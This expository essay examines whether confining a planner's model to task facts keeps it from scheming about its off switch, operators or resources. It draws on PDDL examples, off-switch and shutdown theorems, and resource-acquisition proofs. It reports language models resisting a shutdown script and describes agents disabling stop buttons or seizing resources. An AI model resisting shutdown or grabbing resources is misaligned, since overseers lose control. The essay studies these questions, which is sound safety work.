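# Model confinement as a safety property of planning agents

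## How an agent plans with a supplied model

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. The program that does this, called a planner, uses a model of the task, which is a formal description of the possible situations, the available actions and what each action changes. The planner tries out candidate sequences in the model before any action is taken in the world. A model is supplied if a person writes it and gives it to the planner, and learned if a system builds it from data.

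Model confinement is the idea that the model supplied to a planner limits the plans it can form. Suppose the model covers crates and floor cells but has no term for the planner's off switch or for the operators who run the planner and can stop it. The planner then seemingly cannot form a plan about either, and some people hold that this makes the planner safe. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a planner uses its model and how much of the world the model leaves out.

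### A task written in PDDL

The standard language for supplied models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee under Drew McDermott designed it for a 1998 competition, so that rival planners could run on the same problems. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the committee's manual, restricts the language to the "physics" of a task, which covers what can be true, which actions are possible and what effects they have. It excludes advice on which action suits which goal.

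Take a warehouse robot that is carrying a crate and has to put it down for a while in one of two floor cells, A or B. A PDDL description comes in two parts. The domain holds for every task of the kind:

```
(define (domain warehouse)
  (:requirements :strips)
  (:predicates (next-to ?x ?y) (robot-at ?x) (free ?x)
               (holding ?c) (crate-at ?c ?x) (parked ?c))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to)
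    :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (next-to ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?c ?x)
    :precondition (and (holding ?c) (robot-at ?x) (free ?x))
    :effect (and (crate-at ?c ?x) (parked ?c)
                 (not (holding ?c)) (not (free ?x)))))
```

The problem gives the objects, the starting state and the goal for one occasion:

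```
(define (problem park-crate)
  (:domain warehouse)
  (:objects dock cell-a cell-b crate1)
  (:init (robot-at dock) (holding crate1)
         (next-to dock cell-a) (next-to dock cell-b)
         (free cell-a) (free cell-b))
  (:goal (parked crate1)))
```

The names with question marks are slots. Filling the slot in `(free ?x)` with the object `cell-a` gives the fact `(free cell-a)`, which is either true or false. A fluent is a fact that actions can make true or false, so `(robot-at dock)` is a fluent, but `(next-to dock cell-a)` is not, because neither action can change it. A state specifies whether each fact is true or false at one moment. In the starting state, any fact missing from the `:init` list is false. Because `(free dock)` is not on the list, the robot cannot simply drop the crate at the dock.

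An action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can take it, and an effect, which lists what changes. Everything else stays the same. For example, the effect of `put-down` doesn't list the robot's position, so the robot stays in the same cell.

Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses that predicates "have no intrinsic meaning". A human reader takes `free` to mean a clear patch of floor that nobody needs for anything else, but the planner uses it only to identify which cells satisfy the third condition of `put-down`. Replacing `free` with `blue` throughout would not change any plan.

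The agent interprets its goals just as literally. In the 1998 manual's example, someone has a dictionary and a briefcase at home, with a paycheck in the briefcase, and wants the dictionary and briefcase at the office. Moving the briefcase also moves its contents, so the goal includes the condition that the paycheck be at home, and any solution has to take the paycheck out first. Without that condition, a plan that carries the paycheck to the office would also solve the problem.

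### Finding a plan

*Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) uses the usual notation s′ = γ(s, a), which means that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ. It is valid if, in the supplied model, each action's precondition holds when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end, regardless of what the plan would do in reality.

Search means generating such states until one satisfies the goal. In the crate task, the robot can start by moving to cell A or cell B. In either cell, the only possible action is then to put the crate down, which achieves the goal. The task has five reachable states and two valid plans, each two actions long. PDDL also lets the writer assign a number to each action and ask for the plan with the lowest total, but if both moves have the same number, the two plans tie. Which plan the program returns then depends on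 something incidental, such as the order in which it generates states.

Real tasks are too large to list this way. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a planner that won a track of the 2004 planning competition, and illustrates it using a delivery problem with two parcels, three cars, one truck and seven locations. Each parcel can be at any of the seven locations or inside any of the four vehicles. Together with the vehicles' possible positions, this makes 11,616 combinations, and a third parcel would multiply that number by eleven.

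Planners use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to try the promising states first. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, explains that the planner gets this estimate by solving an easier version of the task in which no action ever makes a fact false. In the crate task, for example, the robot would count as being at the dock and in cell A at once after moving. The length of the plan for the easier version is the estimate for the original task. This matters for confinement because the planner derives the heuristic, too, from the supplied model, without needing experience of other warehouses.

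### The warehouse outside the file

In reality, cell A is in front of the emergency-stop panel, so a crate there blocks access to the panel, while a crate in cell B doesn't. When operators can reach the panel, they press stop in 10% of runs. A run that nobody stops succeeds 95% of the time. None of this is in the two files, which list both cells as free.

The files are typical of classical planning, the simplest and most studied kind, which assumes a finite world where a single actor makes all the changes and every action has one certain result. An operator pressing a button is an outside event, so a model of this type has no natural way to represent it. Most real environments violate at least one of these assumptions. According to the slides on classical planning that accompany *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, the resulting prediction errors are acceptable if they are rare and their consequences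 mild.

Engineers can reduce the errors by changing the building. Nau's example is Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon Robotics. Its warehouse robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor, slide under a portable shelving unit and carry it to a person who picks out the items. In a place like that, a robot can carry out an action with little further deliberation. The stickers make the robot's movements predictable, but they don't help with a panel that the modeller never considered.

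*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) gives the general condition that the model must be faithful enough to the real world that carrying out the plan there achieves the goal. The crate model meets this condition, since both plans get the crate parked. The paper adds that people have often built a model and its goal together by hand, keeping only the effects of actions that bear on the goal. A modeller working this way would have had no reason to include the panel.

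### Chance and expected score

Many planners allow for chance. Their model is typically a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to the possible results of each action and, in its most common form, a numerical reward to what happens. The planner cannot know in advance which state it will face, so it computes a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. It prefers the policy with the highest expected score, which is the average over outcomes weighted by probability, Σ pᵢxᵢ, where outcome i has probability pᵢ and score xᵢ. An action that earns 10 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing has an expected score of 8. In some versions later rewards count for less than early ones, and in others the planner must reach a goal with certainty at the lowest average cost. The writer of a supplied model chooses the probabilities and rewards along with everything else in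 it.

### Supplied models, learned models and language models

Geffner divides AI programs into solvers and learners. A solver, such as a classical planner, computes the answer to a problem from its description, without training. A learner learns a function from data or experience, then applies it. A classical planner can therefore handle a domain that nobody has posed before, while a learner needs experience of related problems.

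MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans by searching with a model it has learned. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three functions, which are trained together. The first turns the observations so far, such as an image of the board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which move to play and how well the game will go from there. MuZero uses these functions to run a tree search over hypothetical moves, with 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in the Atari video games. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though, unlike AlphaZero,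 it was not given the rules.

MuZero was trained to predict moves, values and rewards. Its hidden state did not have to correspond to pieces or squares, and it has, in the paper's words, "no semantics of environment state attached to it". A person can read all the warehouse files and confirm that they contain no emergency stop, but MuZero has no readable list of what its model represents. If somebody had switched the system off in the middle of games during training, and this had affected its rewards, the hidden state could have come to carry information about the shutdowns because that improved the predictions.

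Learned models are also more accurate in some situations than in others. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model generalises poorly when it evaluates unfamiliar ways of playing, and that the system copes partly because its learned predictions of good moves keep the search where the model is accurate. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, which are exact for any sequence of moves. But a trained network guides its search through those rules, so even with a supplied model, the choice of plan can depend partly on something learned.

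That point matters more for a language model, an AI system trained on text. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models the same kind of PDDL files that a classical planner takes. Their prompt casts the language model as a professor of AI planning and supplies the domain and the problem, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of rules for a valid plan. The language model writes out a plan, which a separate program checks step by step because the plan isn't guaranteed to be valid. The language model also isn't guaranteed to find a plan when one exists. Some language models now solve about as many competition tasks as the best classical planners. But while a classical planner has only the files, a language model also has, in its parameters, whatever its training left there about warehouses, crates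 and emergency stops.

Developers can instead have the language model write the PDDL, which a classical planner then solves. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) describes research as shifting broadly toward this approach because it separates interpreting a request from solving the resulting problem. The planner searches only within the PDDL file, but the language model, which has wide knowledge of the world, decides what the file contains.

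### Why shutdown, operators and resources

An instrumental subgoal is worth achieving only as a means to something else, and a few such subgoals, including staying switched on, are useful for nearly any goal. This is why the off switch gets so much attention. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, uses the deliberately harmless example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play if it is turned off, so being turned off scores very badly by its own measure, and Omohundro expected a sufficiently powerful robot of this kind to resist. Space, time, energy and matter would also help with almost any goal. Operators matter here because they control both the switch and the supply of these resources.

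Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, made the part about shutdown precise. In their game a robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Let the action be worth U and being off be worth 0. If the robot treats the human as a random process that lets it proceed with probability p, then waiting is worth pU on average, while acting at once is worth U. Whenever U is positive and p is below 1, acting at once wins. No instinct for survival comes into it. (Their remedy is a robot that is unsure what the human wants and takes a press of the switch as evidence.)

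Researchers disagree about how far this holds. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain means would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue these means to the point of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the idea that power is useful for most ends, but doubts that it helps much in predicting what an agent will do unless one knows the agent's goals. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute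 power.

Many goals are easier to reach if an agent keeps running and has more resources, and this modest version of the argument is enough to explain the worry. But the robot in the off-switch game can compare its two options only because its model contains a switch and a human who might press it. Omohundro applied the argument to every architecture, including theorem provers. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objected that such algorithms have no use or meaning outside the search space that people define for them. A classical planner working from the two warehouse files is a very clear example.

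## The argument that a confined planner cannot scheme

To scheme, in the sense at issue here, is to choose an action because of what it does to the off switch, the operators or the supply of resources, when the task asked for no such thing. The argument that a confined planner cannot do this runs as follows:

1. The planner's output depends only on the supplied model and the goal.
2. The supplied model has no term for the off switch, the operators or the acquisition of resources.
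3. So the planner never chooses a plan because of its effect on any of these.
4. A planner that never chooses plans for that reason is safe in the respect that matters.

Premises 1 and 2 together amount to representational confinement, meaning that the choice of plan depends only on the supplied model and that model has no term for the thing in question. A PDDL goal adds no vocabulary, because it is a condition on the model's own facts. A user can ask the crate planner to keep operators away from the panel only if the domain file has predicates for operators and panels. Step 3 should follow from the first two premises. Premise 4 is a judgement about what safety requires and cannot be proved.

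The argument targets one step in the usual reasoning about instrumental subgoals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out that reasoning in three steps: staying on would help with many goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. Confinement blocks this reasoning without assuming anything about the agent's values. The crate robot would succeed more often if nobody could stop it, but the planner cannot use that fact because it is not in the files.

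### The invariance proof

Write F for the planner's program, M for the supplied model (including the starting state) and G for the goal, so that the plan is F(M, G). Take two possible worlds, w₁ and w₂. They differ in some fact outside the model, such as the position of the emergency-stop panel, but in both of them the planner receives the same M and the same G. By premise 1,

plan in w₁ = F(M, G) = plan in w₂.

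The same argument applies to any fact outside the model, so changing such a fact cannot change the plan as long as the files stay the same.

In the crate task, the two plans tie. Suppose the planner returns the one that uses cell A because it generates that state first. The crate then blocks the panel. If an electrician moves the panel to the wall behind cell B, the files stay the same, so the planner again sends the crate to cell A, where it now blocks nothing. The planner would also choose cell A if the panel were removed altogether.

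By contrast, a planner whose model included the panel, and which maximised the probability of success, would park the crate in front of the panel. If a stopped run counts as a failure, parking there succeeds in 95% of runs, while parking in the other cell succeeds in 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. If the electrician moved the panel and someone updated the file, the planner would park the crate in front of the panel's new location.

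The proof holds for any F. A planner with a thousand times the computing power is still a function of the same two files, so better search cannot make the plan depend on the panel. The argument needs small changes to cover real programs. If a planner makes random choices, the plan is F(M, G, r) for some random number r, and moving the panel cannot change the probability of any plan as long as r does not depend on the panel. If a planner stops after a fixed time and returns the best plan so far, the plan depends on the computer's speed and on anything that affects it, such as the temperature of the room. Limiting the number of states the program examines, instead of the seconds it runs, removes this dependence.

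The condition that the files stay the same matters more. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines exactly what the proof rules out. A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value x would change the decision D in at least one situation. In symbols, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some ε, where ε stands for all the chance factors that make up a situation. This can happen only if a chain of cause and effect leads from X to the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program never receives an applicant's race, but it receives their high school, and in the example race influences which school a student attends. Its predictions can therefore respond to race.

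The warehouse could contain a similar chain. Suppose a camera fills in the list of free cells, and an operator is standing in cell A to use the panel. The camera reports the cell as occupied, `(free cell-a)` drops out of the problem file, and the planner sends the crate to cell B. The model has no term for operators, yet an operator's position changed the plan. The proof still holds, because the problem file changed, but leaving operators out of the model does not guarantee that the planner receives no information about them.

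### From no response to no reason

Step 3 is about why a choice is made, while the proof is about what the choice responds to. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two. In a response, a variable affects the decision. In an instrumental control incentive, the decision affects the variable and, through it, the agent's score. In the camera example, the planner responds to the operator, but its model contains no action that would make the operator move and no score that would improve if the operator moved.

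*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent acts because of an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

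We can apply the test to the crate by breaking the tie, so that the plan using cell A costs 4 and the plan using cell B costs 5. The planner picks cell A, and the crate blocks the panel. If parking in cell B were guaranteed to block the panel too, the plan for cell B would still cost 5 and still be the worse plan, so blocking the panel was no part of the reason for picking cell A. The reason was the lower cost, since a guarantee that the plan for cell B would also cost 4 would have made the two plans equally good.

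Ward and colleagues also describe a coffee-fetching robot whose model includes other people's attempts to switch it off. Resisting those attempts is a step in its plan, but it would skip that step if somebody guaranteed that it would stay on, so the test counts the resistance as intended. The robot and the crate planner differ in their models, and on this account, an agent's intentions depend on the world as its own model represents it. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because in his model the pedestrian and the uncle were two people.

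This makes it easy to misjudge a confined planner from outside. In the real warehouse, the plan affects access to the panel, which in turn affects whether the run succeeds. An observer who assumed that the planner was making the best choices for the real warehouse would see it repeatedly place crates in front of the panel and conclude that it meant to put them there. Ward and colleagues show that judging an agent's intentions from its behaviour gives the same answer as judging them from its model if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it keeps choosing well as its environment changes. The crate planner is not robustly optimal, which the observer could discover by moving the panel.

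In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn that experiment into a definition. They count a system as an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and they argue that only such a system is trying to influence a variable. The crate planner passes this test for anything in its files. For example, it switches to cell B if `(next-to dock cell-a)` is deleted. It fails the test for the panel, as step 3 requires.

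Kenton and colleagues, however, argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The same applies to a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Such a policy might block a panel out of habit, because doing so was rewarded during training, and keep aiming at the old spot after the panel had moved. Failing to respond to a change is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Step 3 holds for the planner on its own, but extending it to the whole arrangement requires the further assumption that nobody selected the files or the program according to how runs turned out in the real warehouse.

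### Three readings of "cannot plan about shutdown"

People who say that a confined planner cannot plan about shutdown may mean that it cannot represent shutdown, that it has no reason to influence shutdown, or that it cannot affect shutdown. The proof supports the claim about reasons. The claim about representation is premise 2, which a person establishes by reading the files. Causal confinement would require the claim about effects, that carrying out the plan leaves the switch unaffected in the real world. The proof does not support that claim, and the crate in front of the panel is a counterexample to it.

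An agent can also have a reason to want an outcome that it is unable to bring about. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. They wanted a definition of incentive that excludes such cases, because an outcome that an agent cannot influence does not affect what it does.

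A remark in *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) seems to favour confinement. The paper calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to, and gives MuZero as an example. Thornley writes that we can say with some confidence that MuZero doesn't know people could shut it down and can't prevent them. Simplifying slightly, whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want.

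Of these two conditions, ignorance and inability, inability alone would be enough. If MuZero has no means of preventing a shutdown, the contents of its model and its objective make no difference. Ignorance alone is not enough, because the crate planner is as ignorant as MuZero but directs a robot that can put a crate in front of the panel. Nobody can read MuZero's learned model, so the evidence for its ignorance has to come from what its training contained.

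Thornley contrasts MuZero with an imaginary agent called Robot, which has a goal, knows that people could shut it down, and can interfere with its off switch. Thornley proves a theorem about agents like Robot, which can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent believes that a press is less likely if it tries to prevent one than if it leaves the button alone, and more likely if it tries to cause one. Under some mild-looking conditions, an agent with these beliefs that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press. The crate planner has no beliefs about buttons. When the crate goes into cell A, the real probability of a stop drops from 10% to zero, but the planner's model doesn't represent this change. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this planner, which is good support for step 3.

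It gives less support to premise 4. Thornley first describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thornley later asks for an agent that will also leave the button operational and within people's control. An agent that understands buttons would usually meet both descriptions or neither. The crate planner never tries to prevent anything, but it fails the second description because it puts the button out of reach.

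A system can also represent everything and, in principle, have no reason to influence it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that estimates how likely statements are to be true, including statements about people and about the effects of its own forecasts. The paper calls the program disinterested because its training would never reward a forecast for its effects. The ideal, like the proof above, is an invariance. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, the predictor must give the same answers about the relabelled events as about the original ones.

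One of their examples shows what this excludes. A point moves along a line, one step left or right at a time, and the predictor's published forecast makes the step it favours more likely. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast probability of a step to the right exceeds one half when the point is at z. Left and right are interchangeable in this set-up, so the invariance requires b(−z) = −b(z), and hence b(0) = 0. To steer the point to +5 from either side, the predictor would have to push it right at 0, which needs b(0) > 0. The invariance therefore rules out steering to +5, but it allows steering towards 0, which satisfies the equation.

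| System | What it might influence | Can represent it | Has a reason to influence it | Can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate planner | The stop panel | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero | Its own shutdown | No | Makes no difference | No |
| Thornley's Robot | Its own shutdown | Yes | With many goals, yes | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues' predictor | The events it forecasts | Yes | No, by design | Yes |

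### What speaks for the argument

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early, similar proposal in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky imagined a general AI that would work like Google Maps. Its program, as sketched there, would loop through a fixed list of possible actions, predict each outcome from a fixed body of data, score the outcomes by what the user asked for, and report the best action. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) called this kind of program a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no reason to trick its user because its instructions are to calculate a route and display it, not to maximise anything.

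The safety of Karnofsky's tool comes from the person who decides whether to act on its plan, rather than from confinement. The tool would predict at least as well as a person, from more data than any person could process, so it could know all about off switches. Tallinn replied that a trivial "master" program could take that person's place, for example by repeatedly asking the tool which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Confinement is less vulnerable to this reply, because connecting the crate planner to a robot removes the person but adds no terms to the model, so the proof still applies. The question about oxygen also can't be expressed in a model of crates and cells.

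Tallinn also suspected that the Google Maps AI was either a narrow system, safe only because it was well below human level in some crucial respect, or a general one that seemed safe because people pictured it doing narrow jobs. A defender of confinement can accept the first description. One commenter more or less did so in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, which argued that a program choosing how to explain its plans would be choosing effects on its reader. The commenter pictured a tool as something that searches a map of a simple world for a route, and wrote, "There are no dark secrets lurking in the soul of A*." A* is a search algorithm that always extends the route with the smallest sum of distance so far and estimated distance to go. In a planner, both numbers come from the supplied model, so a programmer can account for every step. The commenter granted that the map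 might be wrong and the code might have bugs, and recommended trial runs until people trust the model. The commenter also accepted that such tools could plan where to put products on shelves but could not plan corporate strategy.

The evidence on language models that Thorstad reviews shows the appeal of a structural guarantee. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still managed to answer further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three language models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. The results therefore depended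 heavily on wording. The crate planner avoids this problem because it receives no message about shutdown.

Confinement also makes mistakes easier to correct. If operators find a crate in front of the panel, they can move the panel, and by the invariance proof the move will not change where the planner puts the next crate. A planner that blocked the panel for a reason would look for a way to block it again. Engineers can treat the confined planner's hazard like a badly placed conveyor belt, which is probably the best argument for premise 4.

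Some harms require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that training which never rewards progress towards such a harm would very rarely produce a system that causes it. A similar argument applies to planners. Suppose that defeating every means of stopping a robot took twenty separate steps, and that each had an even chance of happening by accident. All twenty would happen about once in a million runs. But putting a single crate in front of a single panel needs no coordination, and a planner's accidents are not independent. The same program with the same files breaks the tie the same way every time, so twenty warehouses with the same layout would each end up with a crate in front of the panel. Placing a crate in front of an unmodelled panel is also an honest mistake, which Bengio and colleagues exclude from their guarantee, along with misuse.

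### Which premise each objection denies

Some objections deny premise 1, that the output depends only on the supplied model and the goal. The premise can fail through leakage, in which knowledge from outside the supplied model influences which plan the system chooses. A language model that plans from PDDL files has plenty of such knowledge. Information can also return from the warehouse if developers revise the files or retrain the planner based on its results, so the panel's effect on success can shape later plans even if nobody mentions a panel. Premise 1 is also hard to check for a large trained network, because a programmer cannot trace it line by line as they could a short search program.

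Premise 2, that the model has no term for the switch, the operators or resources, can fail in ordinary files. A modeller may need to include both a battery level, which is a resource, and a pause command, which is an interruption. People are even harder to leave out when the task involves them. Some designers deliberately give up premise 2 and try to reach step 3 another way, with an agent whose model includes the off switch but which plans as if pressing it did nothing.

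The crate in front of the panel counts against premise 4, because carrying out a plan can disable the switch even though the switch played no part in choosing the plan. Misuse also counts against the premise. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that collects objections to Karnofsky's proposal, notes that people can misuse even a successfully boxed tool. Whoever writes the supplied model can also write a harmful goal into it.

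A different kind of objection, based on competition, is compatible with all four steps of the argument. In his exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn expected rival groups to face enormous pressure to improve their systems' predictions and to cut the time the systems spend waiting for people. If planners with richer models win out, the argument may be sound but apply to very few of the systems people use.

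## Resources and interruption inside a task model

According to premise 2, the supplied model has no term for the off switch, the operators or the acquisition of resources. Many useful models do not meet the condition on resources, because a planner that ignores a robot's battery will send the robot on trips it cannot finish. Slides from the IPC 2023 planning competition introduce planning with numbers through a task in which an agent has to visit several places in a three-dimensional grid and return, using a limited battery that it can recharge. *Competition Domains*, a page from ICAPS, the main academic conference on planning, describes tasks from 2002 in which a truck's fuel use is proportional to the square of its load, so a plan that splits a load of 4 equally between two trips uses 8 units of fuel instead of 16.

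Plans for the Settlers task, from the same competition, consist mostly of gathering resources. Patrik Haslum proposed the task, and *The Settlers Domain* traces it to computer games in which players collect raw materials and turn them into increasingly advanced industrial plants. A planner that solves Settlers accumulates resources because they help it reach its goal, as Omohundro expected of capable AI systems in general.

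### Taking resources from places the goal ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved conditions under which an agent will acquire resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They were writing about very powerful AI systems, but the agent in their proofs is a planner with a perfect model. It knows what every action does and picks the best sequence of actions.

The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action aᵢ in each region i, and the region's state changes from sᵢ to Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ). The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, matter, or a technology that makes further actions possible. The agent's score is the sum of the scores for each region's final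 state, U = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ), and it picks a strategy with the highest possible U.

The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region ends in. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns whatever resources it needs and yields some new ones. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later give it back.

The first two theorems assume that the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch. In the first, if the lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because doing so does not lower the agent's score. In the second, u is the best score the agent can get elsewhere without using the region's resources. If those resources would allow a score above u, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The third theorem extends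 this result to an agent that cares about the region a little. If the region's state can change the score by at most Δ, the result still holds when the region's resources allow a score elsewhere above u + Δ.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of symbols, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose region A starts as 000 and region B as 101, and the agent scores a point for each 1 in A and nothing for B. Using A alone, it can burn one 0 and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns everything in B, it can fill A with 1s and score 3. It loses nothing by burning B's 1s, since they don't count toward the score. Now suppose each 1 in B is worth half a point. B's state can then change the score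 by at most 1.5, but B's energy is worth 2 extra points in A, so every optimal strategy still burns something in B.

The proofs assume that the agent always finds the best strategy, that scores add up across regions, and that regions affect one another only through the shared pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical program could maximise perfectly, and that their agent is outside the universe it acts on. The proofs also assume that the region is in the model. If the agent has no actions in a region, it cannot act there to gain resources. The theorems therefore apply to everything in a confined planner's model, but give the planner no reason to take anything the model leaves out.

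Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the theorems unsurprising, since an agent that cares nothing for a region will obviously not treat it well. Thorstad also doubts that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity would have such crude preferences. That doubt has little force for a classical planner, whose preferences are this crude. Thorstad adds that designers choose the weights and could give a high one to the region where people live, in which case the agent would move resources into it. This is correct, but indifference is the default in a hand-written goal. The goal `(parked crate1)` gives weight only to the crate, so a modeller who wants the planner to spare something else has to write that in.

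### How many batteries the planner takes

Suppose the warehouse robot can carry up to three batteries, but the third belongs to a forklift that is not part of the goal. Each battery independently has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a run, and the robot keeps going as long as at least one works. With n batteries, the run succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1ⁿ, which is 90% with one, 99% with two and 99.9% with three.

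A planner that maximises the probability of success takes all three batteries, because 99.9% is more than 99%. If the robot could carry twenty and the file listed twenty, it would take twenty, even though the tenth adds only nine chances in ten billion. By Ward and colleagues' test, the planner intends the extra reliability, because it would have no reason to take the forklift's battery if two batteries were guaranteed to give 99.9%.

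A planner asked for a 95% chance of success can stop once its plan reaches that probability. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, in *Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, call this kind of goal AtLeastProb, and call the goal of maximizing the probability of success MaxProb. AtLeastProb goals are common. Goldman (2013), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, lets the user choose a number ε and looks for a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) requires an agent to reach each of its goals with probability at least 0.8.

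The threshold alone does not keep the planner from taking a third battery, because a plan with three also has at least a 95% chance of success. As in the first theorem, the spare does not lower the score. The planner must also prefer smaller plans or use a procedure that ends early. The planner in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (2013), for example, builds a plan piece by piece, calculates the probability of success as it goes, and stops when that probability reaches the threshold. If it added batteries one at a time, it would stop at two.

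A penalty for each battery taken can have the same effect, even on a planner that maximises its expected score. If success earns 100 points and each battery deducts 1, the expected scores are 89 with one battery, 97 with two and 96.9 with three, so the planner takes two. But if success earns 1,000 points, taking a third battery raises the expected score.

| Goal | Batteries taken |
|---|---|
| Maximise the probability of success | 3 |
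| Reach 95% with as few batteries as possible | 2 |
| Maximise the score, with 100 points for success and −1 per battery | 2 |
| Maximise the score, with 1,000 points for success and −1 per battery | 3 |
| Reach 99.95% | No plan exists |

The states and actions are the same in every row, so the differences come from the goal. The model does limit the resources a plan can use, because a PDDL file has to name every object in advance. *The Settlers Domain* mentions that this was awkward for a task about building things, and that the competition's version had to include spare names for whatever the planner might build. But if the file names every battery in the building, the planner can still take all of them, including those needed elsewhere. A modeller could leave the forklift's battery out of the file, but only after realising that the forklift needs it.

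The boundary does more to limit the kinds of things a planner can acquire. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that an agent which accepts any sufficiently good plan is safe, because it could reach almost any threshold by building a second, powerful agent. In a model of crates and batteries, no sequence of actions builds an agent, so a modest threshold is safer there than in a model of the whole world.

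### Interruption under another name

A classical model has no outside events, so nothing in it can interrupt the robot. Probabilistic models often include interruptions. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that many tasks have unavoidable dead ends, situations from which the goal cannot be reached, especially when actions can fail or resources are limited.

Suppose the robot now has to park the crate and then return to the dock. A modeller reads a year of logs and finds that robots which parked in cell B were disabled in 10% of runs before they got back, while robots which parked in cell A never were. The logs give no cause. The modeller adds a fact called `ready`, makes it a precondition of every action, and writes a separate action for each cell. The one for cell B uses PPDDL, a version of PDDL with probabilities:

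```
(:action park-in-b
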